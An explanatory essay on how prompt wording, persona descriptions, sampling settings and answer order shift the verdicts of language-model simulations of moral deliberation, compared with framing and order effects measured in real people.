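# How prompt wording and persona descriptions change the conclusions of simulated moral deliberation

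## What a simulated moral deliberation is and what has to be chosen to run one

In a simulated moral deliberation, someone asks a large language model a moral question, instructs it to write as one or more particular people, and records what those people conclude. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that produces text after training on an enormous body of human writing. The simulated people may answer alone, or argue for several rounds and then vote.

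The *simulator* is the model that writes all the words. A *persona* is a description of a person for the simulator to play, and a *simulated deliberator* is the simulator reasoning about the question in that role. The *verdict* is the final answer, from either one simulated deliberator or a group. The *setup* is every choice made by whoever runs the exercise, including the model and the method of counting votes.

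### How a language model arrives at a verdict

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how a language model generates text. The model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks, and computes a probability for every token that could come next, written $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$. Software draws one token from that distribution and appends it to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. A paragraph of moral reasoning that ends in "she was not at fault" takes perhaps a hundred of these steps. The model does not change between requests, so apart from the randomness of the draw, only the text can make the answer differ. Any part of the text can do this, including the dilemma, the order in which the possible answers appear, and the word that introduces them.

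The *prompt* is all the text the model receives before it starts to write. Most commercial models divide it into a *system message*, which holds standing instructions, and a *user message*, which holds the current question. Personas usually go into the system message. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, simulated policy debates among South Koreans. In the system message, they told the model that it was a South Korean citizen and gave it an age, sex, region, education, occupation and household, followed by a short life story.

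*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why a model can write as such a citizen. Developers first train a model to predict how documents continue. To predict a novel or a forum thread well, the model has to capture the goals and manner of the people who speak in it, so it learns to write as many different characters. A second phase of training refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users meet. A persona prompt therefore asks the model to write as a character other than the assistant its developers worked hard to refine.

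A model given a persona description makes up the character's details as it writes. Shanahan et al. illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it for a while, then has it reveal the object. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers just as well, because no object was fixed at the start. Similarly, the description "a 45-year-old nurse from Leeds" leaves nearly everything about her open, and the model may fill the gaps differently on the next run. One run therefore gives the verdict of only one of the many nurses who fit the description.

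How much the runs differ depends partly on the *temperature*, the setting for randomness. The model assigns each possible token $i$ a score $z_i$, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Suppose only two verdicts are in play and "not at fault" scores 1 higher than "at fault". At a temperature of 1 the model writes "not at fault" in 73% of runs, and at 0.4 in 92%. As the temperature approaches 0 it does so every time. Six simulated deliberators who all share this mild leaning would then vote six to nil, and nobody who saw only the tally could distinguish them from six people with firm convictions.

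A simulation may give different results when it is run again, even with everything held fixed. Microsoft offers a setting for its hosted models that is meant to make identical requests return identical results, but warns in its reference manual that it cannot guarantee this.

Many recent models also have a *reasoning mode*, in which the model writes working text before its answer. The answer continues from this text, so switching the mode on changes the input to the verdict. Users can often set how long the model works (low, medium or high effort), but reasoning models generally don't accept a temperature setting, according to a table that users compiled on OpenAI's forum, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*.

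### Why anyone would want one

Cost is the most obvious reason. Assembling a few hundred citizens for a weekend of informed discussion takes money and months, and a simulation takes neither. Jang and colleagues describe the attraction as an efficient preview: policymakers could see beforehand which arguments will come up, which groups may side together and where disagreement will persist. (Their own tests led them to argue against letting simulated citizens stand in for a public in policy decisions.)

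Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, points out that hospital ethics committees are slow and short of resources, and that only one mix of members considers each case, so nobody learns what another mix would have recommended. He built a system called ADEPT in which six personas, including a disability-rights advocate, an intensive-care nurse and a consequentialist (who judges acts by their results), debate how to share 32 ventilators among 58 patients. They give opening statements, rebut each other and vote by secret ballot for one of four allocation rules. Zohny does not present the result as an answer to the ventilator question. In *Press Replay on Ethics*, a blog post for the Uehiro Oxford Institute, he compares the system to a controlled laboratory and says it is not an oracle.

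The third and most ambitious use is to estimate what people would think after more reflection than they will ever have time for. AI systems already have to settle questions of value, such as whether to refuse a racist joke, and Leike (2023), in *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, expects them to face much weightier ones, such as which drugs are safe enough to approve. He proposed using language models to build towards coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Unlike a preview of a citizens' assembly, which can be compared with a real assembly afterwards, an estimate of long reflection has no real counterpart to check it against, so it is even more important to know what produced it.

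### The Reddit dilemmas

Several research groups take their moral questions from one place, the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole. People describe a conflict from their own lives there and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. A comment that passes judgment must carry one of five tags. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, who tested how stable the verdicts of four models are, gave the tags neutral names for their analysis:

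| Forum tag | Meaning | Neutral name |
|---|---|---|
| YTA ("You're the Asshole") | the narrator is at fault | self at fault |
| NTA ("Not the Asshole") | the other party is at fault | other at fault |
| ESH ("Everyone Sucks Here") | all parties are at fault | all at fault |
| NAH ("No Assholes Here") | nobody is at fault | no one at fault |
| INFO | the account leaves out too much to judge | no verdict |

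The forum also declares an official verdict. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022) explains that 18 hours after a post, a program attaches the tag of the highest-scored comment, which is not necessarily the tag most commenters chose.

Reddit commenters usually side with the narrator. The data behind *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) contain about 1.26 million tagged comments under 7,500 posts. Excluding requests for more information, 57% clear the narrator and blame someone else, 30% blame the narrator, 7% blame nobody and 6% blame everybody. A simulator that cleared every narrator without any deliberation would agree with more than half of the comments, which is one reason to prefer disputed cases. For *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) started with 3,272 posts from the first three months of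 2025 and kept the 1,000 with the most disagreement among commenters. They chose recent posts because these were probably not in the models' training data.

The five categories can also be hard to tell apart. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people sort 100 free-form model answers into them, the two agreed on 66% of the answers. With only two categories, narrator implicated or not, they agreed on 89%. The survey in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) uses two categories from the start, merging "narrator at fault" with "all at fault", and "other at fault" with "no one at fault".

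### One dilemma, six people, three rounds

*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) reproduces this example of a short dilemma from the forum. The narrator had lived with a partner for five years. The partner took a temporary job abroad and broke off the engagement to date other people. As her return approached, the narrator planned to move out and give back her belongings, including her cat. Then her job was extended by eight months, in a place where she could not have the cat. The narrator does not want to keep the cat, and she says this makes the narrator an asshole.

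Suppose a designer wants six people to discuss this and invents a retired veterinary nurse, a law student, a divorced father of two, an engineer who has worked abroad for years, a parish priest, and a tenant who once had to give up a dog. The designer describes each person in about 40 words. In the first round, they take turns speaking for a few sentences each. In the second and third, they respond to one another. Then each casts a private ballot for one of the five verdicts.

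That makes 18 speeches and 6 ballots, so 24 requests, all to the same model. For the last speech of the third round, the prompt contains the 17 earlier speeches. At 60 words each, they total about 1,000 words, compared with perhaps 100 for the dilemma and 40 for the description of the tenant. Roughly one word in thirty describes the tenant, whose opinion the model is supposed to produce, and nearly all the rest is text the same model wrote earlier under other names. Shanahan and colleagues note that a conversation extends the brief characterisation at its start, and may overwrite it.

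The same speeches and votes can produce different outcomes depending on how the designer combines them. Suppose three of the six panelists vote "other at fault", two vote "narrator at fault" and one votes "all at fault". If the largest group wins, the panel clears the narrator. If the designer merges the five verdicts into two, as in the survey above, the panel splits three to three. Under the forum's own rule, the most popular speech would decide the outcome, and that could be the speech of the one panelist who blamed everybody.

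Counting is the last of many decisions the designer has to make. The table lists these decisions, with examples from published simulations and model tests. The last column shows whether each choice describes the simulated people and, if not, whether a panel of real people would face the same choice.

| Choice | Examples | Does it describe the people? |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | six ethical or professional outlooks (Zohny); six citizens, three on each side (Jang and colleagues) | Yes |
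| What each description contains | guiding principle, decision criteria, forbidden arguments (Zohny); demographic facts and a life story (Jang and colleagues) | Yes |
| Simulator | OpenAI's o3 (Zohny); GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash (Sachdeva and van Nuenen) | No; only a simulation has one |
| Temperature and reasoning mode | 0.4 (van Nuenen and Sachdeva); 0 for ballots and 1 for speeches, reasoning off (Jang and colleagues) | No; only a simulation has them |
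| Place of the instructions | system message or user message (van Nuenen and Sachdeva) | No; only a simulation has one |
| Telling of the dilemma | first person or third person (van Nuenen and Sachdeva) | No; a real panel faces it too |
| Answers on offer | five verdicts; four policies; two positions with no neutral option | No; a real panel faces it too |
| Order and labels of the answers | random order, no labels (Jang and colleagues) | No; a real panel faces it too |
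| Goal given to the speakers | find the correct verdict, and do not change sides merely to agree (Sachdeva and van Nuenen) | No; a real panel faces it too |
| Turn-taking | all at once, or one after another (Sachdeva and van Nuenen) | No; a real panel faces it too |
| What each speaker gets to see | the full record of the debate, or only that speaker's own turns (Jang and colleagues) | No; a real panel faces it too |
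| End of the discussion | after three rounds (Jang and colleagues); at agreement, or after four rounds (Sachdeva and van Nuenen) | No; a real panel faces it too |
| Verdict before or after the reasons | both (van Nuenen and Sachdeva) | No; a real panel faces it too |
| Counting | secret ballot and tally (Zohny) | No; a real panel faces it too |

The first two rows also deserve some suspicion, because although they describe people, the designer wrote the descriptions. If the veterinary nurse's file says that she always puts the animal first, her vote is partly decided before the discussion starts. Zohny's persona files even include a field for lines of argument that the persona should avoid, and his blog post lists "Choice of personas drives everything" among the limitations. Still, if the verdict changes when a lawyer replaces the priest, the reason has to do with who is deliberating, which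 isn't the case if it changes when the instructions move from the system message to the user message. The rows that also apply to a real panel fall somewhere in between, since real people may also answer differently when the question is worded differently or someone else speaks first.

The choices in twelve of the fourteen rows don't change the descriptions of the six people. If each of those rows offered only two options, there would be 4,096 ways to run the discussion of the cat with the same panel. In practice a designer picks one, often for convenience, and treats the result as the six people's conclusion, though a different choice might have led to a different verdict.

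## How a change of answer measures the simulator's share of a verdict

Suppose the designer of the cat panel runs the discussion twice, with the same six descriptions and the same facts. In one run the closing question asks whether the narrator was wrong to give up the cat, and in the other whether the narrator was wrong to get rid of it. The first panel clears the narrator and the second does not. It looks as if the wording decided the case, and the reasoning behind that impression goes like this:

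1. The two setups put the same question to the same people.
2. Those people would answer alike under both setups.
3. The simulated answers differ.
4. So the difference comes from the setup.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but any of them can be false in an ordinary simulation. A report that a model's verdict flipped establishes at most the third premise.

### Whether two wordings ask the same question

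The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman held that equivalent descriptions of a choice should lead to the same decision, a principle they called description invariance. Researchers usually took "equivalent" to mean logically equivalent, so that neither description can be true without the other. For example, "85% of patients survive the treatment" is logically equivalent to "15% of patients do not survive the treatment."

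Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, argued that logically equivalent descriptions can convey different information, because speakers do not pick their descriptions at random. People tend to call a cup half empty if it used to be full, so a listener who hears "half empty" learns something about the cup's history as well as its contents. Two descriptions are *information equivalent* only if the speaker's choice between them conveys nothing relevant to the listener's judgment.

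Sher and McKenzie tested this on an older experiment, which McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) describe in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*. In the older experiment, people playing research supervisors gave a team more money when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie reversed the task by telling participants about a very strong or a very weak team and asking them to report its record to a manager. Participants were more likely to report the number of successes if the team was strong. A manager who hears about the 30 successes therefore has some reason, beyond the number itself, to think well of the team.

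"Get rid of" probably works in the same way. Someone who describes the narrator's decision in those words likely thinks worse of it than someone who writes "give up", so a reader who then blames the narrator a little more is responding to real evidence. Here the wording is not evidence, because the designer wrote both versions, but neither a reader nor a simulator can detect that. The simulator learned from text in which word choice usually was informative.

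There is some direct evidence that framing effects in people come from understanding of this kind. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026), participants read a report that girls do "just as well as" boys at math, or the same report with the groups swapped. The wording states that the groups are equal but implies that the second is the standard. Participants who scored better on a separate test of reading such implications were more likely to conclude that the second group had more natural talent.

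A designer who wants to attribute a changed verdict to the setup has to choose edits that add no information about the case. Swapping the order of two answers, or moving the instructions from one message to another, is fairly safe, but retelling the dilemma is riskier. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva expect a verdict to stay the same after an edit to the weather or the time of day, but not necessarily after someone adds a sentence such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted", because a sensible judge might count other people's opinions as evidence.

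For wordings in between, reading the sentences closely isn't enough to tell whether they convey the same information. Logical equivalence is usually clear on inspection, as Sher and McKenzie write in the encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects*, but information equivalence depends on how people talk. The research-team experiment suggests that one could check by telling some people that the narrator behaved well and others that the narrator behaved badly, asking each to describe the decision, and seeing whether the two groups choose different verbs.

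Leaked information does not justify every framing effect, though. In the best-known example, people choose between two programmes against a disease, one with a certain outcome and one with a risky one, and the outcomes are given as either lives saved or lives lost. Both programmes are described in the same terms, so it is unclear what a listener could learn from the wording that would favour one of them. McKenzie and colleagues concede that nobody has established that leaked information explains such cases.

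### Whether the real people would answer alike

Real people change their answers when wording or order changes, sometimes by a lot. A simulator that did the same would be doing its job. What counts against it is *excess sensitivity*:

$$\text{excess} = \Delta_{\text{simulated}} - \Delta_{\text{real}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the change in the share of people who approve when the setup changes. If "get rid of" lowers approval by 20 percentage points among simulated people and by 5 among real ones, the excess is 15 points. The figure can also be negative. A simulator whose answers stay put while real people's answers move is unfaithful too, although it would pass any test of stability.

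The formula needs answers to both wordings from real people like those in the personas. Few designers have these answers. Without them, a large shift supports only a guess about the excess, though the guess is a good one if the change is something a human would never see, such as the position of the instructions.

McKenzie and colleagues raise a deeper problem for the second premise. Description invariance assumes that each person has one best answer, which the wording either reveals or distorts. But someone's values may be too coarse to rank the options, or they may hold two sets of values that conflict, like Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who was torn between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying with his mother. If neither option is better by his own values, he makes no mistake by choosing one under one description and the other under another. The veterinary nurse might be in this position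 about the cat. A simulation in which her verdict flips could then represent her accurately, and the mistake would be to record either verdict as her conclusion.

People may keep their framing effects even after reflection. McKenzie and colleagues asked participants to rate the same ground beef as "85% lean" and as "15% fat", and 45% gave different ratings. After seeing the descriptions side by side, 15% of participants changed a rating, mostly to make the two match. After reading arguments for and against treating the descriptions alike, only 2% changed a rating. Rating beef differs greatly from judging moral dilemmas, and the researchers warn that the results may depend on how they phrased the arguments. Still, a designer who requires reflective simulated deliberators to be stable needs evidence that thoughtful people converge on one answer under every wording.

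### Whether the answers really differ

Since identical runs can end in different verdicts, supporting the third premise takes more than one run per wording. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) uses one answer per simulated respondent and question, generated from one prompt, and warns that it does not estimate variation across reruns or paraphrases. If a designer compared two wordings with one run each, some of the changes in verdict would be noise, and the data would not show how many.

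The size of the problem is easy to work out. Let a simulated deliberator approve with probability $p$ under one wording and $q$ under the other. One ballot under each wording will disagree with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. Two ballots under the same wording disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$ or $2q(1-q)$, and the average of those two is the noise floor. Subtracting gives

$$\text{flip rate} - \text{noise floor} = (p-q)^2$$

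If a simulated person approves 90% of the time under "give up" and 70% of the time under "get rid of", one ballot from each wording will disagree in 34% of pairs. Rerunning the same wording would produce 30% disagreement on average, and the remaining 4 points are the square of the 0.2 difference in approval rates. Reporting that "34% of verdicts flipped" greatly exaggerates the effect of the wording, while "4 points above noise" makes a 20-point shift look negligible. It is better to rerun each wording often enough to estimate the approval rates $p$ and $q$, and to report their difference with its sign.

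A noise floor also has to measure the same thing as the flip rate it is compared with. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that trivial edits to a dilemma flipped 7.5% of verdicts, compared this with an average self-disagreement of 8.3%, and concluded that such edits behave like textual noise. But the two rates are not directly comparable, because self-disagreement has more chances to occur. A dilemma counts towards self-disagreement if any of three identical runs differs from the others, whereas a flip means that one edited run differs from the majority verdict of the three originals.

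If there are two possible verdicts, the proper floor (how often one more unedited run would differ from the majority verdict) is between a third and two thirds of the published one, or roughly 3% to 5.5%. DeepSeek V3's flip rate of 8.2% is below its published floor of 13.4%, which makes little sense if both measure the same kind of change. GPT-4.1 has a flip rate of 7.3% and a published floor of 3.9%. Trivial edits probably have a small effect. Changes to the narrator's point of view flipped 24.3% of verdicts, well above any of these floors.

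Flips are also more common on dilemmas where the simulator has no firm leaning. van Nuenen and Sachdeva put 200 dilemmas to each model 15 times, and in their fitted model, dilemmas with widely varying answers were about twice as likely to flip as those with nearly uniform ones. The reason lies in the scores from which a model computes its probabilities. If a change of wording takes 0.5 off the score of "not at fault" and the temperature is close to 0, that verdict now loses every time if it led by 0.3, but still wins every time if it led by 4. The wording has the same influence on the score in both cases, but the tally changes only in the first. A test set full of disputed dilemmas will therefore show more flips than a set of easy ones, even with the same simulator and change of wording.

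A graded measure is useful alongside a yes-or-no answer because it can show shifts too small to flip the answer. Some providers reveal the probabilities of the possible next tokens, which give a graded measure without reruns. Another way is to ask for ratings. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) had models rate both courses of action in each dilemma under 24 prompts that varied the scale, its direction, the wording and the course to rate. The difference between the two ratings gives a stance between −1 and +1. Across ten models in 23 configurations, the stance still moved by 0.10 to 0.21 between equivalent prompts after Huang removed sampling noise. Yes-or-no answers moved much more, with format effects of up to 0.9 on the same scale. Huang also fits a curve with separate parameters for how strongly a frame pushes the answer and how sharply a model switches sides,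 so that an answer too lopsided to flip is not mistaken for one that resists framing.

### Changing the person and redescribing the person

The first premise also requires that the simulated people stay the same. Replacing the priest with a lawyer may rightly change the verdict, but listing the priest's age after his region instead of before it should not. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) checks the effect of such changes in wording and order by paraphrasing or reordering the attributes of simulated American voters.

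Some changes fall between these cases. A longer description of the same priest adds details that may give good reason for a new verdict. Even a paraphrase can add information, for the reasons above: "retired veterinary nurse" and "ex-vet's assistant" could describe one career, but they suggest different speakers and perhaps a different social class. A clean test of redescription keeps the list of facts fixed and varies only their order and neutral phrasing.

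Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, provide a human benchmark for how much a change of person should matter. They built a persona from the recorded attributes of each of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents and had two models answer 15 attitude questions in each role. Those attributes explained 19% of the variance in the real respondents' answers. Measured in the same human units, the personas accounted for 62% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% with GPT-5-mini. Excess sensitivity can thus arise from descriptions of people as well as from wording. Changing who is described should change the answers, but the answers of real people who differ in the same ways vary much less predictably.

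### Splitting the variation

All these influences fit into one model. Score a verdict as 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval, and write the verdict of person $p$ under setup $s$ in run $r$ as

$$v_{psr} = \mu + a_p + b_s + c_{ps} + e_{psr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over everything, $a_p$ is how much more or less approving this person is than average, and $b_s$ is how far this setup moves everybody. The term $c_{ps}$ is the extra effect that the setup has on this person in particular, and $e_{psr}$ is the noise of a single run. With $\sigma_a^2$, $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_c^2$ as the variances of the first three effects, the simulator's share is

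$$\frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_c^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_c^2}$$

The model comes from *generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for measurements that depend on the experimenter's choice of method. The theory calls each such choice a *facet* and estimates how much of the variance each facet contributes, as *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) explains. It is used mainly in educational testing, where a student's mark should reflect the student and not the examiner. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) applies it to automated essay marking, where 24 versions of the marking software each marked every essay that 300 people wrote on two tasks. In a simulated deliberation, the persona corresponds to the student and the setup to the examiner.

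To estimate the terms, a designer has to run every persona under every setup more than once. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) describes a simpler scheme that uses ten reruns of one fixed prompt to estimate noise and 30 variants of the prompt to estimate the effect of wording.

Here is the calculation for three members of the cat panel. The figures are invented probabilities that each simulated person approves of the narrator's decision.

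| | "give up the cat" | "get rid of the cat" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Law student | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Veterinary nurse | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Panel average | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The overall average is 0.5. The three people's averages are 0.3 above it, equal to it and 0.3 below it, so the variance between people is $(0.09 + 0 + 0.09)/3 = 0.06$. The two wordings' averages are 0.1 above and 0.1 below it, which gives a variance of 0.01. Each person's answer changes by the same 0.2 between wordings, so the person-by-setup term is zero. The total variance is 0.07, and the simulator's share is 0.01/0.07, or 14%.

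Even if a simulation mostly reflects the people in it, a change of wording can reverse its likely verdict. Changing "give up" to "get rid of" lowers approval on the three-member panel from 60% to 40%, and the number of members more likely than not to approve falls from two to one. If each member casts a single ballot, the majority approves in 67% of runs with "give up" and 33% with "get rid of".

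The wording's share is small because these three people disagree a great deal. If their averages were 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 instead, the same shift of 0.2 would make up 60% of the variance, and the panel average would still fall from 0.6 to 0.4. Published shares also depend on how much the simulated people differ. In *Stable Personas* (2026), persona accounts for 92.3% of the variance in simulated people's self-reports, prompt wording for 0.5% and reruns for 6.8%. Those personas were designed to differ in how intensely they expressed a trait, so a large share for persona was to be expected. Using single ballots in the cat example adds a noise variance of 0.18, which lowers the wording's share to 4% without reducing its effect on the panel.

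The simulator can also affect individual verdicts without changing the overall result. If "get rid of" changes the three probabilities to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the engineer becomes less approving and the nurse more approving, but the panel average stays at 0.6. The simulator's share is then 20%, all of it from the person-by-setup term.

Generalizability theory has separate coefficients for these cases. The relative coefficient measures how well people keep their order and ignores any shift they all share. The absolute coefficient, called the index of dependability, counts that shift as error. In the table, the relative coefficient is 1 and the index of dependability is 0.86. The relative coefficient is enough to tell whether engineers are more lenient than nurses. A vote depends on $b_s$, so it's best to report the shift in the panel average beside any share.

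### Why a larger panel does not help

Opinion pollsters reduce error by asking more people. For a simulated panel with $n$ personas, $m$ setups and $k$ reruns of each combination, the error variance of the panel average is

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{nm} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nmk}$$

if both personas and setups are random draws from larger pools. Every term shrinks as $n$ grows, except the second. With one setup, $\sigma_b^2$ remains in full, however many people the designer invents.

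In the cat example, larger panels make the problem worse. With three people, the contradiction between the two wordings might have been put down to chance. With 100 engineers, 100 law students and 100 nurses, and the probabilities in the table, the majority approves in more than 99.9% of runs under "give up" and in fewer than 0.1% under "get rid of". One designer would report about 60% approval and another about 40%. The usual margin of error for 300 respondents is about 5.5 points, so each would have statistical grounds to rule out the other's result.

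*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* makes the same point about a method for detecting, from a model's internal activity, whether it registers that it is being evaluated. Changing the prompt changed how the models ranked, and the paper concludes that averaging over prompts can fix the comparison but averaging over more test items cannot. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends running a small pilot to estimate the variances, then projecting how much error would remain for a given number of items, prompt variants and reruns.

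### Why the share is only a lower bound

Every measure so far detects only change. Suppose a simulator approves of the narrator with probability 0.6 for every persona and wording. All the variances except noise are then zero, no wording produces more flips than a rerun would, and the formula for the simulator's share gives 0 divided by 0. Yet the verdict comes entirely from the simulator, and nothing about the engineer or the nurse affects it. The measures miss the simulator's contribution because it is all in $\mu$, which is constant and so has no variance.

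Some real simulators come surprisingly close to this extreme. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared models that play specific survey respondents with a baseline that uses no information about the individual and predicts the average answer other people gave to each question. The baseline was more accurate than the model in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale. The models' predictions explained between 1.8% and 10.8% of the differences between people that remained after subtracting each question's average.

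Those differences were mostly stable in one dataset. Participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation around the question averages persisted. Most of this stable variation was specific to particular questions, as when the same person is harsh about one thing and lenient about another. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-by-question pattern.

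Stability therefore means more if it comes with a control, a change that ought to alter the answers and does. In *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026), rewording an instruction to answer consistently with a person's earlier answers made little difference, while an instruction to contradict those answers produced clear disagreement with the real person. Ahn and colleagues ran a related control by assigning each person's predictions to someone else in the same study. The small amount that the best model had explained, 4.4%, fell to almost nothing, so the personas in that study had an effect, though a weak one.

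Passing such a control does not show that a persona affects the model as the corresponding life affects a person. This is a second reason the simulator's share comes out too low, because the variance model attributes every difference between personas to the people. The survey data of Suchecki and Florès suggest that much of that difference comes from the simulator. The models' answers correlated 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated typical answer for a profile, but only 0.28 and 0.26 with the answers of the actual person behind it. Rerunning the prompts did not restore the individual variation, since variation between runs was only 12% of the variation that the profile leaves unexplained among real people. A simulated nurse who reliably votes like a nurse inflates $\sigma_a^2$, and with it the apparent contribution of the people, even if few actual nurses would vote that way so reliably.

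A test also cannot detect the effect of anything it holds constant. One of Huang's configurations, GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning off, gave nearly consistent answers to "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?", so it would have passed a check that only flips the question. When Huang replaced yes and no with neutral labels and varied every surface feature, the model favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42 on a scale with a maximum of 1, the largest such bias in the panel. The most obvious constant is the model itself. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, any two of the four models agreed on about 71% of identical dilemmas on average. A designer who varies the wording and the answer order but never replaces the simulator leaves that disagreement out of the estimate of the simulator's share.

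## How far wording and order move real people's moral judgments

To calculate excess sensitivity, a designer needs to know how much a change in setup shifts real people's moral judgments. Psychologists have measured these shifts since the early 1980s, mostly with hypothetical emergencies in which lives are at stake. They reword an emergency or change the order in which people read several.

### Lives saved and lives lost

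The disease problem comes from an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, and McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) reprint its text in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*. Participants choose between a certain programme and a risky one to fight a disease that experts expect to kill 600 people. One group reads that the certain programme will save 200 people, while the risky one has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group reads about the same outcomes as deaths. Under the certain programme 400 people will die, while the risky one has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. In the group that read about saving, 72% chose the certain programme, compared with 22% in the group that read about dying.

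Highly educated people shift almost as far. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) gave 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields a version of the disease problem and a similar one about a nuclear meltdown. In the problem they saw first, 79% of the philosophers chose the risky option when the wording was about deaths, and 32% did when it was about lives saved. In the other group, the figures were 83% and 43%.

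Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, found a strong effect of the same kind in dilemmas where someone dies whichever option is chosen. One is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen and someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. According to Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, people agreed with diverting the trolley more often when diverting it was described as saving the five than as killing the one.

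The average published effect is smaller than the one Tversky and Kahneman found. McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 experiments, with nearly 50,000 participants, that described the same moral case in positive and in negative terms. In the experiments that gave each wording to a different group, the average effect was $d = 0.50$, where $d$ is the difference between the groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation of answers within a group. If people's leanings follow a bell curve and opinion is evenly divided overall, a $d$ of 0.50 means a shift of about 20 percentage points, from 60% approval to 40%.

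Even that estimate may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find something. The collection had noticeably few small studies with small effects, and many results were right at the threshold of statistical significance. When McDonald and colleagues filled in the 93 studies that seemed to be missing, the estimate fell to 0.22, or about 9 points.

That correction assumes that the lopsidedness comes from unpublished studies and not from real differences between experiments. The correction is hard to believe for the disease problem, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman's sample was large and their gaps of 40 and 47 points correspond to a $d$ of 1.0 or more. But the 116 published results for the original disease problem average only 0.55, so the size of the effect in people is uncertain even for the most studied case. The pooled average is also weak evidence about other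 cases, because another 91 results come from light modifications of the same problem and only about 36 come from anything else.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss one way the shift could be reasonable. The psychologist Mandel suggested that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the certain programme is better under the first wording and worse under the second. But wording should then affect answers to the second problem people see as much as answers to the first, and it did not. Participants answered the second problem, which had the opposite wording, more as if it had the first problem's wording. If the simulation is faithful, a designer who puts both wordings to a simulated deliberator in one conversation should therefore expect a smaller shift than from separate conversations.

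### The order of the cases

The order of cases can affect people's moral judgments even when the wording stays the same. Petrinovich and O'Neill presented three series of dilemmas in different orders, and order made a major difference in only one, which contained a single kind of dilemma.

In their 2015 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman measured the effect by having each participant read two trolley cases and rate the action in each from 1 (extremely morally good) through 4 (neither) to 7 (extremely morally bad). One case was always Switch, in which flipping a switch diverts a runaway boxcar onto one person. The other was either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which a lever drops a person into the boxcar's path through a trapdoor.

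| Case | Average rating when read first | Average rating when read second |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

People rated Switch mildly good when it came first, but mildly bad when they had just judged a pushing or dropping case. The share who gave Push and Switch the same rating rose from 24% when Switch came first to 45% when it came second.

People probably carry a principle from one case to the next, as Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012) suggest in *Order effects in moral judgment*. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man off a footbridge, on the ground that one may not kill to save others, finds it awkward to approve of diverting the trolley. Approving of the diversion first has much less effect on judgments of the push. In Wiegmann and colleagues' experiment, 32% said that the agent should not divert the trolley when the series began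 with the most acceptable case, and 68% said so when it began with the least acceptable. For the push, the figures were 76% and 80%, a difference that could easily be chance. Each group had only 25 people, so the sizes of these effects are rough, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman's much larger study also found that order changed judgments of the diversion far more than judgments of the push.

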